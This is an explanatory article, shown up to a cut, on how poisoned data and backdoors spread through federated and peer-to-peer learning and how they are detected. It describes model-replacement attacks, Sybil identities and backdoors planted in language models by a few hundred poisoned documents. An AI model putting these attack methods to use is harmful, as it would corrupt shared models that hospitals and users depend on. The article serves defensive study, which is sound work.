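# How Poisoned Training Data Spreads Through Decentralized Learning Networks, and How It Is Detected and Removed

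## How computers train a model together without pooling their data

Decentralized learning trains machine-learning models on data that stays spread over many computers. Each computer, or node, trains a model on its own data and sends out the result, and then a central server or the nodes themselves average the results. Hospitals use this method on patient records they aren't allowed to share with one another, and phone makers use it on what people type. Averaging lets a node's model benefit from other nodes' data, but it can also give the model behavior that the node's owner never trained, including harmful behavior.

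*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a language model. Sixteen nodes stand for organizations that cannot pool their documents. They fine-tune the model together, which means they take a finished model and train it further on their own examples of requests and answers. One node poisons its copy by training it to refuse any request that contains a certain code word, even a harmless one. The other fifteen never train on such an example. A user who never typed the word would not have noticed the attack, but by the last round the worst-affected of the fifteen refused up to 78% of requests containing it, compared with 5% in a run with no attacker.

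### What a node trains and what it sends

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, and the language model in the example above has seven billion. To train a model, the computer runs it on some examples, measures the error, works out which way a small change to each weight would reduce that error, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. The gradient is the full list of directions and sizes. In local training, a node repeats these steps on its own examples.

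Afterwards the node sends an update, which is either its new weights or the change in them. A receiver that knows the starting weights can calculate one from the other. The node does not send any of its training examples.

Sending seven billion numbers every round takes a lot of bandwidth, so nodes that fine-tune a language model together often train only an adapter, a small set of added weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular type of adapter, the original weights stay frozen. The node trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix and adds their scaled product to the original. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and thin matrices 16 numbers wide, the node trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The sixteen nodes in Biswas and colleagues' study exchange only adapters.

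### One round with a server

Training of this kind with a central server goes by the name of federated learning. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, coined the term at Google and gave the field its standard algorithm, federated averaging. One round runs as follows:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the nodes and sends each of them the current model.
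2. Each chosen node trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes.
3. Each chosen node sends its new weights back.
4. The server averages what it receives, weight by weight, and counts each node in proportion to its number of examples. A node with 2,000 examples counts twice as much as a node with 1,000.

The average becomes the current model, and the next round begins.

Averaging two networks number by number generally doesn't produce a network that works. McMahan and colleagues tested this with two classifiers of handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either original network. This is why every node begins each round from the same model. Several passes of local training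 between averages also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every gradient step, a saving that determines whether the method is practical on phones with slow connections.

### One round without a server

Peer-to-peer learning works without a central server, which can become a bottleneck and which everyone has to trust. Each node exchanges models only with its neighbors, and the graph of who neighbors whom is called the topology. Each device keeps its own model, so there is no single shared one, and knowledge from a distant device arrives only by "hopping" from neighbor to neighbor over successive rounds (Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues, 2025, *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning*).

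The usual algorithm is decentralized parallel stochastic gradient descent, or D-PSGD, which Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, analyzed. In its common form every node first trains on its own data, then sends its model to each neighbor and receives theirs. It then replaces its own model with a weighted average:

new model of node i = Σ_j w_ij × (model of node j)

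The sum runs over node i and its neighbors. Lian and colleagues average first and then apply the gradient, but note that the order doesn't affect their analysis. They wanted to make training faster. A central server has to communicate with all n nodes in every round, whereas even the busiest machine in a network without a server communicates only with its neighbors. On slow networks, they measured training up to ten times faster.

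The numbers w_ij form a table called the mixing matrix, W, with one row for each receiving node and one column for each sending node. w_ij is how much node j affects node i in one round, and it is zero where the two have no link. Every row adds up to 1, so the result is a true average. Lian and colleagues also require that w_ij equal w_ji, which makes the columns add up to 1 too, so no node counts for more than another in the long run.

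Xiao, Boyd and Lall, in *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights*, give a simple recipe that meets both conditions. For two neighbors i and j,

w_ij = 1 / (1 + max(d_i, d_j))

where d_i is the number of neighbors that node i has. Whatever remains of each row's total of 1, the node gives to its own model. A node needs to know only how many neighbors each of its neighbors has. It needs no map of the network and no count of the nodes in it.

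Researchers often call all of this "gossip." In its older sense, the word means that nodes communicate in pairs, and the survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) still uses it that way. Recent work applies it to any averaging among neighbors. For instance, *Decentralized Gossip Learning and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026) has six nodes average in synchronized rounds, with a coefficient that ranges from 0 (keep the local model) to 1 (replace it with the neighbors' mean).

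### Three honest nodes

Take three nodes in a line, A–B–C. A and C have one neighbor each and B has two, so both links get a weight of 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. B keeps 1/3 for its own model, and A and C keep 2/3 each. To make the arithmetic visible, let each model consist of a single number, and let all three start at 5. Local training moves A to 3, B to 6 and C to 12. Then they average:

- A: 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4
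- B: 1/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 12 = 7
- C: 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 12 = 10

That is one complete round. If the nodes then stopped training and only went on averaging, their models would develop like this:

| Node | After local training | Averaged once | Twice | Three times | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5.67 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8.33 | 7 |

A server that counted the three equally would have sent everyone a 7 in the first round. The line of neighbors reaches the same number more slowly.

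A and C never exchange anything directly, so after the first averaging A's model contains nothing from C. After the second, C's original 12 has a weight of one-ninth in A's model, because a third of it reached B and a third of that went on to A. The weight rises to 5/27, about 19%, after the third averaging and approaches one-third with further rounds.

The same thing happens in larger networks. Each new value is an average of values already present, so the highest value can't rise and the lowest can't fall. As long as some chain of links joins every pair of nodes, repeated averaging closes the gap between the two. Metropolis weights also keep the total unchanged (21 in every column of the table), so the nodes can only settle on the average of their starting values. Xiao and colleagues prove this even when links come and go, as long as the links that keep recurring connect all the nodes.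 The speed depends on the topology. In the line of three, the distance of A and C from 7 shrinks by a third with every averaging after the first, and in a long chain it would shrink far more slowly. For the full algorithm, with training in every round, Lian and colleagues prove that the local models converge together, so any node's model can serve as the result.

Many systems use a cruder rule, in which a node gives equal weight to every model it holds after the exchange, including its own. The rows of W still add up to 1, but the columns may not, and then the network's average drifts. Palmieri, Valerio and colleagues (2026), in *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning*, show that a node's long-run influence under this rule is proportional to its number of neighbors plus one. In the line of three, B would have 3/7 of the influence, and the models would settle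 at about 6.86. The effect is larger for hubs with more neighbors. In a network of ten where one node is linked to the other nine and they have no other links, that node would hold 36% of the influence, compared with 10% under Metropolis weights.

### Heterogeneity

Local training took three identical models to 3, 6 and 12. All the nodes were honest, but their data differed. Heterogeneity is the degree to which honest nodes' data, and so their updates, differ. (Papers call data without these differences "IID", for independent and identically distributed, and data with them "non-IID".) Suppose two phones help to train a keyboard that suggests the next word. After "the baby needs a clean", a British owner's messages make "nappy" more likely and an American owner's make "diaper" more likely. Each phone's update makes the other's word less likely, but both updates accurately reflect what their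 owners write.

Averaging doesn't permanently remove the effects of differences like this, because each round of local training pushes the models apart again. Such differences also make the network's topology matter more. In experiments, Palmieri and colleagues found that networks with different topologies learned almost identically when all nodes had similar data, but not when the data differed. Sakarvadia and colleagues placed unusual data on a single node and found that the common averaging rules struggled to spread what that node learned from it to the rest of the network.

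Heterogeneity also makes it harder to keep bad updates out. *Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) points out that if one category dominates a node's data, the node's honest updates push other models toward that category, and a neighbor may mistake this for an attack.

### Where such training is in use

The clearest examples come from medicine. Four American cancer centers formed the Cancer AI Alliance, and one of them, Fred Hutch (2026), reports that the alliance's platform has eight pilot projects. One project aims to predict which patients need early radiation to prevent bone damage. Each center trains the model behind its own firewall on roughly 70% of its records and sends the weights to a central location, which merges them and returns the new model. The alliance's data cover more than a million patients, according to Dana-Farber, another member. The US National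 Cancer Institute is funding a project closer to the case of the poisoned language model. The institute's *Federated Learning* page names four centers that in 2026 are combining locally trained LoRA adapters for the language model MedGemma, to match patients with clinical trials.

The hospitals have good reason to take part. Diniz, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 health studies in *Comparing decentralized machine learning and AI clinical models*. Decentralized training was more accurate than training at a single site in 83% of comparisons, but less accurate than training on pooled data in 78%. Where decentralized and pooled training were both good enough for clinical use, the gap was typically only about one percentage point. In *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia*, which covers 22,234 patients at six sites in five countries,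 the benefit of decentralized training varied with the size of the site and with how much the sites differed.

Phones are the oldest large-scale use of this kind of training. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained a Japanese language model for its Android keyboard in 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 8.5 million phones computing the updates. Google has since built a successor in which phones encrypt the training data itself and upload it to sealed server hardware. Only programs that Google has published beforehand can process the data there, and the system's operator cannot read it.

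The newest use is training language models over the internet, where, unlike in the other uses, privacy is not the concern. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) and let anyone with enough hardware join. Earlier runs, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion weights and Psyche Consilience with 40 billion, admitted only approved participants. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data center. Participants downloaded assigned portions of the training text, which came mostly from the public web. The organizers could read the text, but they could not watch a stranger's machine to see whether it trained on its portion.

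### Why nobody can simply check the data

An engineer who suspects bad examples in an ordinary training set can inspect the files. In a hospital network, the files belong to someone else, often under privacy law, and the network is designed to keep them where they are. The engineer may not be able to inspect the updates either, since they can reveal private data. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple text model, a gradient can show exactly which words a person typed. Google's older keyboard system therefore used cryptography to limit what the server could see of each phone's upload. In the newer system, the examples do leave the phone, but the operator still could not read them, and any check for poisoned examples would have to be part of a program published in advance.

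McMahan and colleagues listed nodes that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems a real system must address, but left them outside the scope of their work. A server or neighbor trying to catch such a node can inspect only the updates it receives, because the examples that produced them stay with their owner.

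## Poisoned data, altered updates and Byzantine participants

An update can be harmful because someone designed it to be, or because its sender unknowingly trained on bad examples. This section distinguishes four cases, which differ in how far the node departs from the agreed procedure and therefore in how much control an attacker gains over the average.

### Four kinds of bad participant

In the mildest case, an honest node follows every rule but trains on examples that somebody else has tampered with. Public web text is an obvious source of such examples. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a campaign that gives website owners links to faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. A node that trains on this material computes its update correctly, and the update gets its usual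 weight in the average. Whoever planted the material can't choose which node picks it up or change the update directly.

A second kind of node poisons its own data but otherwise follows the protocol. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, give the example of people who help to train a social network's content filter and deliberately label harmful posts as safe. The node's owner can choose the examples and add many of them, which raises the node's weight under federated averaging. But the node still computes its update by training, which can't produce every possible update. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1, whatever the data. An attacker who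 changes only the labels is even more limited, and Peng and colleagues assume a fixed limit on how much wrong labels can change a gradient.

These restrictions do not apply to model poisoning, in which a node alters its update directly. The node's owner controls the training software and can set any weight to any value. When the server takes a plain average of ten updates, the altered one still counts for one-tenth, but its values can be as large as the owner chooses.

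A Byzantine node can send anything and can collude with other bad nodes. The name comes from a 1982 puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The term covers broken machines as well as attackers. In peer-to-peer learning, a Byzantine node can send a different model to each neighbor. It still can't change the honest nodes' updates or the rule that combines them. A defense that holds against Byzantine nodes also holds against the same number of any other kind of bad node, so theorists usually assume the Byzantine case. Some authors use the word differently. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for example, calls any attempt to lower a model's general accuracy a "Byzantine attack."

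### Lost accuracy and backdoors

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of inputs. A backdoor leaves ordinary behavior alone and adds hidden behavior that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. In the experiment with sixteen nodes, the trigger was a code word. It can also be a small pattern of pixels added to a picture, or something that occurs naturally. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds while still labeling other pictures correctly. With a natural trigger, the attacker doesn't need access to the input, because anybody's photo of a striped car will activate the backdoor.

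Researchers disagree about which aim deserves more attention. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) studies backdoors because a loss of general accuracy shows up in routine measurements. Shejwalkar and colleagues study untargeted attacks and point out that a small loss may not show up. For example, an operator whose model scores 80% may never learn that it could have scored 85%.

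The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate:

attack success rate = (triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted) / (all triggered inputs)

An attack's success rate means little without a baseline. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' tests, a tenth of the pictures were birds, so a rate of 10% was no better than chance. Syros and colleagues average the rate over all participants, which can hide one badly affected node. A high rate in the last round may be temporary, so Chen and colleagues average over the final tenth of the rounds. They also report accuracy on clean inputs. One attack they tested on shopping records reached a high success rate only at a setting where this accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice.

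### How one update can outweigh nine

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed how much an attacker gains by altering the update. Suppose that the shared model is a single number, now 5, and that the server takes a plain average of ten updates. Training has nearly finished, so the nine honest nodes' changes roughly cancel out. The attacker wants the model to become 1, a change of −4, and sends ten times that:

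new model = 5 + (10 × (−4) + 0) / 10 = 1

The server divides by ten, but the attacker has already multiplied by ten, so the attacker's model replaces the shared one. The method is called model replacement. For comparison:

| Bad nodes among the ten | Change each one sends | New model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5 |
| One, which trains on poisoned data and reports honestly | −4 | 4.6 |
| One, which scales its update | −40 | 1 |
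| Two, which collude and split the change | −20 | 1 |

In a real network, the same arithmetic applies to every weight. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier with 100 participants, ten of them in each round. A single scaled update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing ordinary accuracy. In a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, eight attackers were enough for a 50% success rate. Attackers who only poisoned their data needed far more participants. The paper's introduction gives the number as 400, but its results give 2.5% of the total, or about 2,000. The backdoors faded as honest nodes continued training, but even a weak one in the word predictor stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

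In this pure form, the attack is now mainly of historical interest. A change of −40 stands out among changes of ordinary size, and a server that can see each update can cap it. In 2018 Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that the server couldn't see individual updates, because federated systems were adopting secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates. Chen and colleagues found that more than half of the industrial platforms they listed don't use it, and that scaling noticeably damaged accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic. Capping the size of updates is not a complete defense, though. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained malicious updates to resemble honest ones, and these got past fairly sophisticated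 detectors.

### When poisoned data can do as much as an altered update

Under certain conditions, an attacker who reports honestly isn't much weaker than one who doesn't, despite what the table suggests. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove this in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*.

They consider personalized federated learning, in which each user has a local model and all users share a global one. The system looks for the models that minimize

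Σ_n (error of user n's local model on user n's data) + Σ_n (penalty for the distance between that local model and the global model)

In every round, each user reports a gradient, which is the pull of the user's local model on the global one. An attacker could report a false gradient. By the theorem, if some series of false gradients would bring the global model to a chosen target, then some dataset would bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes, even if the attacker does every calculation honestly. The converse is also true.

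The proof goes through an intermediate step. If the false gradients settle down to a constant, they pull on the global model just as some fixed local model would. The attacker finds that local model and uses it to label a large number of examples. The system then learns the model from the examples, and the model exerts the same pull. For this to work, several premises have to hold:

- Every user's error is a convex function of the weights, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
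- The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is constant.
- The false gradients converge, and the penalty grows without limit as a local model moves away from the global one.
- A user who supplies enough data gets back the model that generated it, whatever the other users supply.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the last premise holds for linear and logistic regression, two of the simplest kinds of model. They also tested the attack on handwritten digits, with ten honest users who had 6,000 images each and one attacker who supplied 2,000 artificial examples. The resulting global model classified every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The artificial examples weren't valid images, because some of their pixel values lay outside the possible range. An equally effective attack with valid values required considerably more data. The gradient attack behind this result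 also failed when the researchers replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the unsquared distance.

Deep neural networks generally don't meet the theorem's premises. Their error isn't convex, and no single set of weights is the correct one, since swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the behavior. An exception is a network in which users train only the last layer and leave the rest frozen. Even then, the theorem applies only if the attacker can produce inputs that the frozen layers turn into particular numbers. LoRA adapters don't qualify, because they sit inside the network and multiply two trained matrices, which makes the error non-convex again. The theorem also describes only the final result of training, so it doesn't cover a backdoor that one update plants in one round and that later fades.

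The theorem can also require a lot of data, and it assumes no limit on the size of each node's dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that simply imposing such a limit was a highly effective defense against data poisoning. It therefore remains unproven that poisoned data can match an altered update for the deep networks in most of this field.

When the theorem's premises hold, the known limits on defending against Byzantine nodes also apply to poisoned data. No algorithm can guarantee anything useful if half or more of the users are bad. If F of N users are bad, no algorithm can guarantee an error smaller than F/(N − F) times the largest difference between honest users' preferred models. With two bad users out of ten, that is a quarter of the difference. Heterogeneity among honest users therefore lets attackers cause error even if they only poison data and never alter an update.

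### How much poison a model needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the percentage of training data that is poisoned, which researchers used to rely on, is the wrong measure for language models. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and trained additional models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. Into this text they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained every combination three times.

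One hundred poisoned documents were too few to implant the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one. The researchers also fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

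The study has limits. Gibberish is a simple behavior to teach, and the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. They also trained each model on a single stream of data rather than across a network of nodes.

Part of the result should still apply to networks. Each node trains its own copy of the model in the ordinary way, so a few hundred poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in that copy, however large the network's total data. If the nodes average after every gradient step, the calculation is the same as training one model on a pooled batch, so about the same number of documents should be enough, whichever nodes hold them.

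The figure of 250 documents can't be applied to most networks, because they train for many steps between averages. Averaging shrinks the poisoned node's change, and the other nodes' clean training works against it. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor. They also found that poison packed densely into a few batches worked less well per document, possibly because a model needs a certain number of successive steps on it. Both findings suggest that 250 documents on one node out of thousands would achieve little. One bad node can have more effect in a small network, as Biswas and colleagues showed in an experiment with sixteen nodes. Bad nodes' share of the weight, and how often they take part, probably matter at least as much as the number of poisoned documents.

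### How realistic the attackers are

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that most experiments give the attacker far too many nodes. State-of-the-art attacks assumed control of up to 25% of participants. For Google's keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy or hijack the phones, avoid malware detection, and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. An attacker with those abilities could make more money from bank fraud. The researchers put the realistic limit at 0.1% of nodes for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device.

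At those levels they found plain averaging "highly robust," but their own figures suggest it is less robust than that. On a handwriting task, data poisoning lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while model poisoning by one node in ten thousand lowered it to 73.4%, which is a serious loss from so few nodes. The case for simple defenses is stronger, since with robust aggregators even 1% of bad nodes usually lowered accuracy by less than one point. For networks of hospitals or banks, they found data poisoning completely ineffective and considered model poisoning unlikely, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software.

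These results cover only untargeted damage. Backdoors can take fewer nodes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used eight attackers among 80,000 participants, or 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic. However, those eight attackers relied on scaled updates and on plain averaging.

Chen and colleagues repeated six backdoor attacks under stricter conditions. Of 100 nodes, 1% to 10% were malicious, and the server picked ten at random each round. The nodes' data and hardware differed, and no attacker scaled its updates. Random selection alone is a major obstacle, since an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 nodes to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. Several attacks that had looked reliable in idealized tests became erratic, especially on tabular data, and adding malicious nodes didn't always help. Some backdoors still reached high success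 rates on several image and text tasks. The servers used plain averaging with no defense, which Chen and colleagues justify by noting that only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they list offer a robust aggregator.

### Fake identities

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that an attacker doesn't have to break into anyone's phone. One computer can run many simulated phones, each of which joins as a new participant. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) explains that the attack suits federated learning well because aggregation rules weight participants by their number or by the sample sizes they declare, so extra identities add weight. One attacker among nine honest nodes has a tenth of the weight in a plain average. With eight more identities, the attacker has half, and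 no robust aggregator can guarantee anything. If the server doesn't check how many examples each node has, a single node can also get half the weight by claiming nine times as many as each of the others.

Cao and Gong's fake participants had no real data, only the global model that the server sent them. They repeatedly pushed it toward a model that performs badly. On the shopping records, fakes equal to 10% of the genuine participants cut accuracy by 32%, even though the server discarded the most extreme values for each weight and was given the number of fakes.

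Shejwalkar and colleagues set this case aside, assuming that a company keeps fake accounts out. They argue that a company with millions of them should fix its identity checks before it deploys federated learning. That is a fair answer for a company that controls its own app. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024), which shares an author with the earlier paper, divides systems by how well they keep fakes out. In well-protected systems such as Google's keyboard and Apple's Siri, the threat is a few hijacked devices, under 1% of participants. In systems built on insecure third-party platforms or social media accounts, fakes may exceed 10% of participants. Networks of cameras and routers fall between the two, since an attacker could hijack a few devices and use their data to make many fakes more convincing.

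Open networks are the hardest to defend because they are designed to admit strangers. Syros and colleagues note that researchers have shown Sybil attacks to be feasible in many peer-to-peer systems, from streaming to file storage. Their own backdoor attacks succeeded with well-placed attackers making up 5% of the nodes, or three in a network of 60. The language model Covenant-72B was trained over the internet on an open network of this kind.

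An open network can make new identities harder to create or give them little influence. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tests such measures in a network whose nodes vote on whether to accept a new model. When 300 fake nodes made up 30% of the network, weighting votes by each node's record of useful contributions led to the right decision 84.2% of the time. Requiring every newcomer to solve a five-second computing puzzle gave 62.8%, and weighting votes by the money each node had staked gave 47.6%. Weighting by record protects only against newcomers, though, because an attacker could build a good record before attacking.

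### Incidents so far

The studies above rely on proofs and simulations, and none documents a poisoning attack on a federated or peer-to-peer system in use. The lack of documented attacks is weak evidence that none has happened, since a good backdoor leaves accuracy unchanged and an operator who found one might not announce it.

The public cases from 2026 involve web text. Landymore's report on Poison Fountain, the campaign to feed faulty code to crawlers, gives no evidence that the campaign has damaged a model. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and reports that misinformation groups got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. This doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model's training, because a search summary can repeat a page it has just retrieved. Both campaigns still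 matter to networks that train on public text, because they could turn an honest node into a source of poison without its owner's knowledge.

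## How averaging carries poison from node to node

A node can spread poison even if it trains only on clean data. When it averages a neighbor's poisoned model into its own, it picks up a weakened copy of the backdoor, and in the next round it sends that copy to all its neighbors. Such an honest node is a carrier. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, observed carriers in networks of image classifiers. Only the attackers trained on poisoned pictures, but honest nodes with no direct link to an attacker also acquired the backdoor from their honest neighbors. The owner of such a node has no obvious way to find the attacker, since a poisoned model doesn't show whether its sender planted the backdoor or received it from another node.

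### A backdoor on one node of 33

Sakarvadia and colleagues set out to help useful knowledge spread, but their experiments also measure the spread of poison. They simulated networks of 33 nodes with a scale-free topology, in which a few hubs have many links and most nodes have few. All nodes received a similar mix of ordinary data, and one also held unusual data, which the researchers made by planting a standard backdoor in 10% of that node's examples. In the image tasks, they put a red square in the corner of a picture and changed the picture's label to a fixed category. In a language task made of number sequences, they replaced everything after the number 100 with a string of 2s. Accuracy on test data with the same backdoor is therefore close to an attack success rate, and the node that held the unusual data behaved like an attacker who poisons data but otherwise follows the protocol.

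The nodes trained for 40 rounds, making five passes over their data in each round. The usual averaging rules spread the backdoor poorly. In one network of 64 nodes, every node learned the ordinary images, but only nodes near the source learned the backdoor well. That is unsurprising, because only one node had poisoned data, while all of them trained on ordinary images.

The backdoor's spread also depended on where it started. In separate runs, it started on each of the four best-connected nodes, and it reached fewer other nodes when the starting node had fewer links. It spread further in networks with more links. In networks made of three tightly connected communities, it spread less easily between communities when few links joined them.

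To help rare knowledge travel, Sakarvadia and colleagues had each node give more weight to well-connected neighbors:

weight of model j = e^(R_j/τ) / Σ_k e^(R_k/τ)

The sum runs over the node itself and its neighbors. R_j measures how well connected node j is. One version uses the node's degree (its number of links), and another uses its betweenness (how often it lies on the shortest path between two other nodes). The constant τ, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the rule favors the best-connected model.

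Compared with the usual rules, this weighting raised accuracy on the unusual data by an average of 123%, with little or no loss on ordinary data. It also did better than an equal average of all 33 models, which is what a server would compute. An equal average gives the one unusual model only 1/33 of the weight, while a hub's neighbors can give it much more.

The gain would help a hospital with rare cases to share, but the rare knowledge in these tests was a backdoor, so the 123% also measures how much the weighting helps poison spread. Sakarvadia and colleagues warn that their method can spread malicious data as well as benign data, and that networks need safeguards to detect and remove it. The risk depends on which node is poisoned. All their tests placed the backdoor on one of the four best-connected nodes. A node with few links would get less weight from its neighbors under the new rule,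 so its poison would presumably spread less. Adopting the rule therefore makes a network's hubs more attractive to attackers.

### An equation for the spread

Pan and Tang (2026), in *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, describe the process with an equation modeled on the mathematics of epidemics. Poisoned updates play the part of the infection, and honest training plays the part of recovery. Each node i has a number s_i(t), the strength of the backdoor in its model after round t, and s(t) is the list of these numbers for the whole network. From one round to the next,

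s(t+1) = (I − Λ) W s(t) + u

The right-hand side has three parts:

- **Mixing**, W s(t). Every node replaces its strength with a weighted average of its own and its neighbors', using the same mixing matrix W that combines their models. A poisoned node with clean neighbors gets weaker, and its neighbors get worse.
- **Decay**, (I − Λ). Honest training has no use for the backdoor and gradually overwrites it. Node i loses a fraction λ_i of its strength in each round. Λ is a table with these fractions on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and I is the same kind of table with ones on its diagonal. For bad nodes, λ_i is zero.
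- **Injection**, u. Bad nodes add fresh poison in every round, and honest nodes add none.

If the attackers keep going, the strengths settle at values that no longer change. Write A for (I − Λ)W. Setting s(t+1) equal to s(t) gives the steady state

s* = (I − A)⁻¹ u = u + Au + A²u + A³u + …

The first term is the poison that attackers inject, and the second is what reaches their direct neighbors after one averaging step. The third term is the first to include poison that carriers have passed on. Pan and Tang prove that the sum stays finite if a chain of links connects every pair of nodes and at least one honest node has a positive decay rate.

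They also give an upper limit for an honest node d links away from an attacker who injects an amount u_s, when all honest nodes have the same decay rate λ:

s_i(t) ≤ u_s × (1 − λ)^d × [1 + (1 − λ) + … + (1 − λ)^(t−d)]

Poison moves only one link per round, so a node d links from the source has none before round d. After that, the limit on how much poison the node can hold rises over time, and it is lower for nodes farther from the source.

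### Four nodes in a line

Suppose four nodes form a line, A–B–C–D, and use Metropolis weights. Every link gets a weight of 1/3. B and C each give their own model a weight of 1/3, and D, which has only one neighbor, gives its own model 2/3. A, the attacker, ignores the models it receives and sends out the backdoor at strength 1 in every round. (In the equation, A's row of W is all zeros and its entry in u is 1.) The other three nodes start clean.

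Without decay, B's poison level is 1/3 after the first round. In the second round, B averages A's 1, its own 1/3 and C's 0 to get 0.44, while C gets a third of B's 1/3, or 0.11. Poison first reaches D in the third round, when D gets a third of C's 0.11. With 20% decay, the honest nodes average in the same way and then keep only 80% of the result.

| Rounds | B, no decay | C, no decay | D, no decay | B, 20% decay | C, 20% decay | D, 20% decay |
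|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| In the limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Without decay, all three honest nodes end up as poisoned as the attacker, A. A's level of poisoning stays fixed, and the others only average, so nothing removes the poison. This happens even though A is outnumbered three to one. C and D receive nothing directly from A, so they take longer to reach its level.

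Decay changes how much poison each node ends up with, as well as how fast the poison spreads. B settles where each round's incoming poison equals the poison that training removes: 0.8 × (1 + 0.44 + 0.20)/3 = 0.44. C and D settle at lower values, so distance now gives lasting protection. Gabrielli and Tolomei saw the same pattern in a real training run on a ring of nodes with one bad node, where the backdoor survived only a limited number of links from its source.

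Pan and Tang's upper limit is much less informative here. With 20% decay, it allows strengths of up to 4.0, 3.2 and 2.6 for B, C and D, far above the actual 0.44, 0.20 and 0.11. It accounts for decay along the path but not for the dilution that occurs whenever a node averages a poisoned model with cleaner ones. It ranks the nodes correctly and gives the earliest round in which poison can arrive, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much poison arrives.

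### What the linear equation leaves out

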